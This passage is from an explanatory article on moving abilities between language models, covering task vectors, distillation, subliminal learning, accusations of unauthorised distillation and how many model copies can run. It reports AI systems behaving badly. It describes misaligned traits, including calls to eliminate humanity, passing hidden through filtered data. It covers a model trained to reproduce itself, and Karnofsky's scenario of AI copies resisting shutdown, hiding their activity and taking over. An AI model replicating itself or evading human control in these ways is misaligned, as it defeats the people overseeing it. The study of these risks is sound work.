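When answers could be up to 512 tokens long, moving 64 matrices into the Gemma base model raised its score from 6% to 14% (from three correct answers to seven). The instruction-tuned model that supplied the matrices, the donor, got 15 right. In the Phi pair, the best transplant at that length raised the score from 36% to 40%, which matched the donor's score.

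When answers were limited to 32 tokens, a transplant between the Phi models raised the score from 6% to 12%, above the donor's 8%. Yoon and colleagues interpret this as the two models' parts working together, but with only 50 problems, these scores represent three, six and four correct answers. The researchers also tried transplanting five different numbers of matrices and reported whichever scored best on the same 50 problems, so luck could account for much of the gain. Anyone who can transplant a donor's matrices already has the donor, which did at least as well in most of these tests.

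### Why developers still retrain

Few developers seem to rely on any of these methods. In their survey of industry practice, Jiang and colleagues report that developers often fall back on retraining or distillation to move abilities between model families, because the families differ in architecture, tokeniser, training data and goals. They think unit matching is often insufficient when the architecture changes a lot. Even within one family, a company may have to choose between staying on the old base model and repeating its specialised training on the new one.

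The survey also examined public documents for 28 models. It found limited evidence that three of them were upgraded by capability transfer, and no evidence that transfer was central to upgrading any of the 28. Companies don't publish everything they do, so the real number could be higher.

The experiments help explain this caution. Adding weights works best when the models share an architecture and a recent ancestor, as the OLMo 2 results show most clearly. Matching the models' units can partly make up for separate training, but the evidence comes from image networks much smaller than today's language models. UNLOCK works between models of different sizes, but the target must already be almost able to perform the skill. None of these experiments shows a model gaining a large body of facts missing from its own training.

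When a base model receives a modest update, a developer can reasonably try the old task vector first, since the arithmetic takes very little compute and even a bad result may be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. The resulting model needs the same tests as a newly trained one, because it can have a good average score and still fail in one area, as Qwen did in mathematics. If the new base model comes from another family, the developer will usually have to train it, either on the original task data or on answers from the old model.

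## Training one model on another model's outputs

A developer who can't move weights into a new model can instead train it to reproduce the old model's outputs. This is called distillation, with the old model as the teacher and the new one as the student. The two can differ in size and architecture, and distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The student still needs training, though, and it mostly learns what is in the teacher's answers to the chosen prompts.

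### Matching probabilities or copying text

Suppose a text begins "The dog chased the" and only three words could come next. The teacher and the student give them these probabilities:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher, temperature 2 | Student, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70% | 50% | 52% | 41% |
| ball | 20% | 25% | 28% | 29% |
| car | 10% | 25% | 20% | 29% |

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

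KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and the sum covers every word. At normal temperature, this gives 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.099. The result would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly.

Training on this loss changes each word's score in proportion to p − q. "Cat" goes up by 0.20, "ball" goes down by 0.05 and "car" goes down by 0.15, so one example teaches the student that a dog is more likely to chase a ball than a car. If the student sees only the teacher's text, and that text continues with "cat", training raises "cat" by 0.50 and lowers the other two by 0.25 each. The student could still learn that "ball" is more likely than "car", but only from many sentences in which the teacher sometimes picked one of those words.

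Large models often give nearly all the probability to one token, so the alternatives hardly affect the loss. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean dealt with this by dividing both models' scores by a temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The loss becomes

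L = T² × KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

where p_T and q_T are the softened probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for "car" doubles to 20%. The divergence is about 0.031, and multiplying by T² gives 0.124. Without that factor, a higher temperature would make the training steps much smaller.

Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities usually requires the teacher's weights, and it is much simpler if both models use the same vocabulary. Training on the teacher's text requires neither. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers that the teacher generated, and is the form of distillation most outsiders can use.

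### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model that trains only on its teacher's answers learns to continue good partial solutions. When it later generates its own answers, it continues from its own text, and an early mistake can leave it in a position that none of the training examples covered.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student generate the answer. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token in that answer. If the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", the teacher gives "54" a very low probability, so the training program can correct the mistake where it happened. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer would only show that something in the solution was wrong.

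The loss is usually KL(q ‖ p), averaged over the positions in the student's own answers. Because the student's probabilities, q, come first, the loss is largest where the student gives high probability to words that have very low probability under the teacher. In the dog example, the loss is 0.117.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this with reinforcement learning, starting from the same version of Qwen3-8B, which had already trained on a teacher's answers:

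| Further training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting those used to train the teacher. It also raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. That difference is one problem out of 30, but it agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a student can learn methods it lacks from a teacher.

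Training a student to match a teacher also passes on habits unrelated to the skill being taught. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy OPD* that a teacher's probabilities combine what it learned from reinforcement learning with preferences it already had. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a small teacher's probability for a useful step from 10% to 20%, while a larger student already gives that step 30%. Ordinary on-policy distillation would lower the student's probability towards 20%, even though the teacher had learned to take the step more often.

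The method trains the student on the change in the teacher's probabilities. In this example, the teacher's odds of taking the step rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Applying that factor to the student's odds would raise its probability from 30% to about 49%. A setting controls how strongly the student follows the change. The idea resembles a task vector but uses probabilities instead of weights, so the models can differ in size as long as they share a vocabulary.

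When a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights taught one with 8 billion, this method scored 8.3 points higher than ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and 3.4 points higher in code. With a 4-billion-weight teacher, training the student took about 15% as long as reinforcement learning on the student, not counting the teacher's own reinforcement learning. Including the teacher's training, the team projects a saving of only about 15% when four students share one teacher. Combining training from several subjects also made the student worse at following instructions than teaching that skill alone.

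### How much ability passes over

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training on its output looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT unless the training data closely covered the task.

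The raters had been responding largely to style. The imitation models had learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised answers, which someone who doesn't check the facts can easily mistake for accurate ones. More imitation data made little difference, but starting from a better base model helped a lot. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from improving their base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

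In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with six smaller models trained on its answers. The training data consisted of about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek had generated several solutions to each problem and kept only correct ones. The smaller models started as Qwen and Llama models, and their additional training was entirely supervised.

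DeepSeek also gave one of the same starting models, Qwen2.5-32B, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training on R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

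The student came fairly close to a teacher with over 20 times as many weights. Reinforcement learning on the same model left it much further behind. Later training methods have improved on that result. *DAPO* (2025), for example, reached 50% on AIME 2024 with the same base model and half as many steps, still far below the student's 72.6%. The size of the student also matters, since the smallest one, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9%.

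DeepSeek's result conflicts with the earlier study less than it might seem to. Its students started from much stronger base models, already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and their training examples covered the same kinds of problem as the tests. As with the 13-number updates to Qwen, much of what the students needed was probably already in their weights. Training a small model on 800,000 mathematics and coding answers is unlikely to give it all of R1's factual knowledge.

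Distillation can also replace part of pre-training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple measured this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They could predict the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

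If a good teacher already exists, a student learns more from it than from ordinary text, but only up to a certain amount of training, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary pre-training does as well or better. If the developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, spending the whole budget on pre-training the student usually works better. A company that sells a large model and several small ones stands to benefit most, because it can reuse the same teacher.

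Improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, because a weak student couldn't model the stronger teacher's probabilities well. Someone with a small student may therefore get better results from a moderately good teacher than from the best one available.

### Teaching a network from scratch

DeepSeek's student models had all been pre-trained. In Hintze's experiment with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the student model started with random weights, so everything it learned had to come from its teacher.

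The teacher generated the student's training text without any prompts. Each sample began from the end-of-document token and ran to at most 1,024 tokens, and the software sampled every token from the teacher's unmodified probabilities. The only filter removed samples that kept repeating one token. Hintze saved students at stages from 25 million to 2 billion training tokens, then trained each one 20% longer while lowering the learning rate.

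To score the students, Hintze used seven benchmarks and calculated the share of the teacher's margin over chance that each student had recovered:

recovery = (student's accuracy − chance) ÷ (teacher's accuracy − chance)

For example, if guessing scores 25%, the teacher 70% and the student 40%, the recovery is 15 ÷ 45, or one third. The 2-billion-token student averaged about that. Renting an H200 chip for the two days this took would cost $100 to $200, while an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, would need about three days.

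The student agreed with its teacher most often on text similar to the teacher's own samples, and agreement fell as the text became less similar. The student also retained more of the facts in which the teacher had the highest confidence. This makes sense because obscure facts rarely appear in text that a model generates without prompts, and the student can't learn facts that are missing from the teacher's outputs.

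It is unclear how far more training would take it. The curve that best fits the results levels off at a recovery of 0.41, give or take 0.09, but a straight line fits about as well. Hintze estimates that a student trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its teacher knows, which doesn't agree with a curve that never passes 0.41. The divergence from the teacher's probabilities also seemed to be approaching a minimum above zero. Even after 100 billion tokens, the fitted curves put the student's perplexity on Wikipedia articles at 20, compared with the teacher's 14.5. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

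The students did learn one short program almost perfectly, since memorising a short text is clearly much easier than learning all of a model's knowledge. Hintze was studying whether language models could reproduce, so the students also trained repeatedly on this program, which contained everything needed to sample a model and train its successor. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a program and had to learn it through fine-tuning. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the students' copies worked, and many were exact. The student trained on 800 million tokens wrote out a program that trained a grandchild model.

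The experiment had no comparison network trained on the same amount of ordinary text, so it can't show how much faster the teacher made the student learn. It does give a rough idea of what each way of reproducing this model would take:

| Method | Time | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 1.2 GB file | About 10 seconds at 1 Gbit/s | None | The same weights |
| Teach a fresh network | About 2 days on one H200 | About 2 billion tokens from the teacher | About a third of the margin over chance |
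| Repeat pre-training | About 10 years on one H200 | 36 trillion tokens | Similar ability, different weights |

The last estimate assumes that the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Pre-training needs about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, so one chip would take about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, or 90,000 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $180,000. A thousand chips could finish in under four days if they divided the work perfectly, but the total cost would be the same.

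Training a new model from scratch on the teacher's outputs is therefore roughly a thousand times cheaper than repeating the pre-training, but the resulting model is much worse. Most people have no reason to do either for a model like this, because they can download the weights for free. When the weights aren't available, an outsider will normally start from another open-weight model and train it on the teacher's outputs only to add abilities it lacks.

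### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the expected format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest.

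When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl 12% of the time, while the student trained on the numbers chose it more than 60% of the time. Training on numbers from a teacher with no preference for owls didn't have this effect.

Harmful traits also transferred. The team fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make some models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on the teacher's number lists began giving such answers, including calls to eliminate humanity, even though the team had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems also gave malicious answers.

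The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass its preferences on to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, but according to an OpenAI developer, these two models share the same initial weights.

A small example shows why it matters whether two networks start from the same weights. Suppose a network's output about numbers is 2w and its output about animals is 3w, where the weight w starts at 1. If a teacher raises w to 1.2 to change its animal output from 3 to 3.6, its number output also rises from 2 to 2.4. A copy of the original network trained only to output 2.4 for numbers must also raise w to 1.2, which changes its animal output to 3.6. Another network might calculate the same original outputs as 2u and 3v, using separate weights. Training it on the numbers would change u but not v, so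 its animal output would stay at 3.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a student starts with the same weights as its teacher had, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's weights changed, whatever the inputs are. The proof covers only a single tiny step that matches the teacher's outputs directly. The team also tested the idea by training small image networks on their teachers' meaningless outputs for pictures of random noise. Without training on any digits, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

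Later tests have narrowed down when this happens in language models. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that most of the effect comes from the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have picked different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer, and so did small changes such as rewording the prompts.

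The transfer is sometimes harder to stop. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to ordinary text and report that the trait survived even when a different model paraphrased every training example, and that it also passed between different models. This may be a different mechanism from the one that works through numbers, because ordinary text can carry a preference in its content and tone.

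A developer who trains a new model on the outputs of an older one built from the same base model can't rule out an inherited fault by reading or filtering the data alone. The developer should test the new model itself and know which model generated its training data.

### Distillation without permission

Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, but AI companies' terms generally forbid customers from using them to train competing models. Since 2025, American companies have accused Chinese rivals of doing this on a large scale. Training on a model's answers is different from stealing its weights, which would give the thief an exact copy.

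Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms:

| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
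| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek went beyond collecting answers to imitate and had Claude grade answers against written criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributes each campaign to a particular company "with high confidence" but didn't publish the underlying records.

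In June 2026, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators and White House officials, a copy of which Bloomberg saw. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic linked 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators connected with Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* dates the exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

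On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

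The agencies advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already agreed to share information about such campaigns. Eastland reported in June that two senators were planning an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly use American models' outputs.

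The companies have said little in response. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter. After the advisory, Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some text written by AI.

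China's Ministry of Commerce said the U.S. accusations had no basis in evidence or law, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

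The charge of double standards has some substance. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over the lyrics in its training data, and Anthropic argues that its use of them was fair use. But training on the outputs of a model with openly licensed weights is different from training on outputs in breach of a company's terms, and the advisory doesn't always distinguish between the two. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone use it.

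### How much of the progress it explains

Anthropic writes that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), in the Chinese state-run press, quotes the former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

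The reported amounts of data are too small to replace pre-training but large enough to matter in post-training. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges linked to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens, they would add up to 28.8 billion. That is less than 0.1% of the 36 trillion tokens used to pre-train Qwen3, but almost two thirds of the 45 billion used to post-train the smaller Olmo 3 model. The number of exchanges is also 36 times the number of examples used to teach reasoning to R1's student models. But an exchange can be anything from a full solution to one small step in a programming session, and the published figures don't show how many exchanges a company used in training.

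Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek is much smaller, at 150,000 exchanges. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples R1's student models received, although DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method, and later papers such as *DAPO* have made it work on open base models without a teacher. Distillation alone therefore can't explain that part of R1's success.

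The advisory is least convincing on dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Anthropic released the oldest Claude model on the list. GPT-5, also on the list, came out in August 2025. DeepSeek could have used the data to train later versions of R1 and V3, but it couldn't have used most of it to train the original models that surprised the industry.

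The timing also limits what Claude Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3's weights in July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's outputs could have affected only the last weeks of training. Training in those weeks can still make a large difference to a model's skill at programming and agentic tasks.

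The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, but distillation is only one of the reasons. DeepSeek's report on V3 states that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. About 95% of it paid for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, a stage that a few billion tokens from another model couldn't have replaced. If DeepSeek did use American models' answers, it probably saved most on work that the figure leaves out, such as collecting expert solutions and finding out which training data works.

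Anthropic also warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student trained on a teacher's programming work gets few examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests. Whether the student refuses them depends mainly on its own developer. Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass on the teacher's refusals when the student comes from a different base model.

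US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a more optimistic conclusion from the accusations, saying that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", Broadband Breakfast reports. A company that only imitated other models would find it hard to overtake them, but Fu and colleagues improved students that were larger than their teachers, and a developer can continue training a student with reinforcement learning after distillation.

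## Running many copies of one model

Making a second copy of a model costs almost nothing, but running it requires machines that somebody has to pay for. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman compares AI software to Microsoft Windows, which a company can install on as many machines as it likes if it pays what Microsoft charges.

The number of copies that can work at once depends mostly on how many chips are available, and a developer that has just trained a large model already has a lot of them. People disagree about how many copies those chips could run.

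### What a running copy needs

The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, takes up 64 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 chip. To produce one token, the chip multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 64 billion per token. If the chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, it could produce about 6,250 tokens per second if arithmetic were the only limit.

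A single user would get far fewer tokens per second. The chip has to read all 64 gigabytes from memory for every token, and at 3.35 terabytes per second it can do this only 52 times a second. Over 99% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

Inference software processes conversations in batches. It reads each weight once and uses it to compute the next token of every conversation in the batch. One copy of the weights can serve dozens of conversations at once, so a company that runs 30,000 agents doesn't need 30,000 copies in memory.

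Each stream does need some memory of its own. The software stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so the chip doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In a network with 64 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, one token takes up 262 kilobytes. An agent working with 100,000 tokens of instructions, code and notes would need 26 gigabytes, which is more than the H100 has left. Many newer designs store less, for example by having most layers use only recent tokens, but long inputs still need a lot of memory. Memory makes up nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

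Electricity is a smaller part of the bill. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling might double that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's power would cost 14 cents, compared with about $2 to rent the chip.

### How many copies the training chips could run

As in full fine-tuning, each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, this gives

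training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

inference ≈ 2 × N operations per token

Dividing the training computation by the computation needed to generate one token gives 3D, so the computation used for training could instead generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The model's size cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

Suppose a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In another 90 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens. A stream at 100 tokens per second produces about 778 million tokens in that time, so the chips could run about 58,000 streams at once.

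The same calculation for Olmo 3, with 5.5 trillion tokens and 47 days of training, gives about 41,000 streams. That is 40 for each of its 1,024 chips, at a rental cost of 5 cents per stream per hour.

This estimate is optimistic because it ignores memory. Two H100s sharing one copy of the weights could read it about 100 times a second and would have 96 gigabytes left over. Eighty streams would get 1.2 gigabytes each, enough for only about 4,600 tokens in the example network. If every stream were an agent with 100,000 tokens, only three would fit on each pair of chips, and the whole cluster could run about 1,500 agents instead of 41,000. Each agent would cost $1.33 an hour. It would also run at less than half the speed, because the chips would have to read the stored results as well as the weights for every new token.

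Reasoning further reduces the amount of finished work. If nine tenths of a model's tokens are private reasoning, each stream completes only a tenth as many answers as it would if every token went into answers. But the formula leaves out some of the computation used in training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) mentions reports that the AI company xAI used roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. For a model trained like that, the estimate of 58,000 streams would double.

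### The workforce argument

If a model could do any job that a person can do remotely from a computer, the chips that trained it could almost immediately run a workforce of copies. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed that such a model would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The training computation would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead run several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year.

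The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and could find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still defeat them through numbers and resources if the systems worked together to do it. He left the question of why they would do so for later essays. He answered the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that a large population of AI systems could probably protect itself, for example by recruiting human allies or hiding what it was doing.

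The model he assumes is very different from the one in the standard estimate. A network with 500 billion weights, running at 100 tokens per second, would match his 10¹⁴ operations per second. But training that network on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1/22,000 of what he assumed. His workforce of hundreds of millions therefore depends on a forecast that human-level ability will take an enormous amount of compute to train but fairly little to run. If training takes much less compute, human-level ability may arrive sooner but with far fewer copies.

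Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a number between these estimates in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Speed may explain part of the gap between his millions and the 58,000 streams. Someone talking at 150 words per minute produces about 3 tokens per second, so a stream at 100 tokens per second is about 30 times as fast. Together, 58,000 streams would write as fast as 1.7 million people talk, although writing speed is a poor measure of useful work.

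More chips could also make each copy better. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* describes a model's output with the formula

output ∝ I × T^c

where I is the computation spent running the model and T is the computation spent training it. The exponent c measures how much inference a developer can save by training more, and Epoch AI puts it at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A developer with twice as many chips can double both I and T. With c at 1, this doubles the number of copies and also makes each one twice as productive for the same computation, so total output rises fourfold.

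The formula assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work. This is reasonable when each copy serves a different customer, but less so when thousands of copies share a project and have to wait for each other's results. Epoch AI also warns that developers can usually trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude, and that rising output could affect prices and reduce the gains.

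### When each task takes more computation

Fewer copies can run at once if a model needs a lot of computation for each task. Ord made this objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), after OpenAI's o1 model had greatly improved its answers in mathematics by reasoning for longer. If developers reach human-level performance by spending 100 times as much computation on each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, so the 58,000 streams would do as much work as 580. The later version of the essay adds that the result could be slower work instead of fewer copies.

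Each task would also cost more. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a stream producing 100 tokens per second costs $3.60 an hour. If a system needs 100 streams to do the work of one person, it costs $360 an hour, which is more than most skilled workers earn. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* therefore suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more than human labour for a while. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed society.

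As a rule of thumb, Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about 0.7 times as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. To match the gain from ten times as much pre-training, a developer would need about 27 times as much inference per task, so a fixed set of chips could do only a 27th as many tasks. If the developer instead used ten times as much computation for pre-training, split evenly between a larger model and more data, each token would take only about 3.2 times as much computation to process.

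This loss may not last or apply everywhere, partly because developers can vary the amount of inference from task to task. They can use 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and run thousands of copies on easier work with little compute for each.

Developers can also train a model to reach the same answers with less computation. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, did this repeatedly. It used its network to search through many possible moves and countermoves, then trained the network to predict the result of the search directly. The improved network played better without searching and made the next search better. Ord thinks this method could lead to very rapid progress if it worked for general AI systems. If it did, it would also make human-level systems cheaper to run in large numbers.

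### Agents at work in 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's published figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is about half of the 58,000 streams in the standard estimate, and it excludes all the work Claude did for customers. Karnofsky's workforce is about 10,000 times larger.

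The agents worked with people rather than as 30,000 independent researchers. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but a person still supervised that work. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas the company measured. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work. OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

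An outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some idea of what this workforce achieves. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

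Doubling the speed of a leading laboratory is a large effect, but much smaller than one might expect from tens of thousands of extra skilled researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic removed a lot of information from the published report, which makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

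Ord's objection also fits some of the evidence, such as the high cost of running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its maximum reasoning setting. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. However, laboratories already find it worthwhile to run thousands of agents, even though none can do a researcher's whole job. The period Ord described, when a system can replace a person but costs more, may therefore be short or come only in some occupations.

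### Learning separately and pooling the results

Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital models can share knowledge more efficiently than people can by talking, writing or showing each other, because exact copies of a model can run on different machines. Each copy can learn from different data, and then all the copies can adopt the average of their weight changes. Models that Hinton calls "mortal" can't do this because their weights work only on the hardware that learned them.

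Suppose two copies of the taxi network start with weights of 1.6 euros per kilometre and 0.40 euros per minute. One trains on rides in the city centre and the other on rides to the airport:

| | Per kilometre | Per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Change from city rides | +0.30 | +0.04 |
| Change from airport rides | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Average change | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| New weights for both copies | 1.95 | 0.47 |

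Both copies are now closer to the real tariff of 2 euros and 50 cents, and each has benefited from rides that only the other one saw. In general, for n copies with weight changes Δ₁ to Δₙ,

θ_new = θ_old + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

If each copy takes one simple training step on the same number of examples, averaging the copies' weights gives exactly the same result as one model taking a step on all the examples together. Large training runs rely on this when they divide each batch of data among many groups of chips and combine the results after every step.

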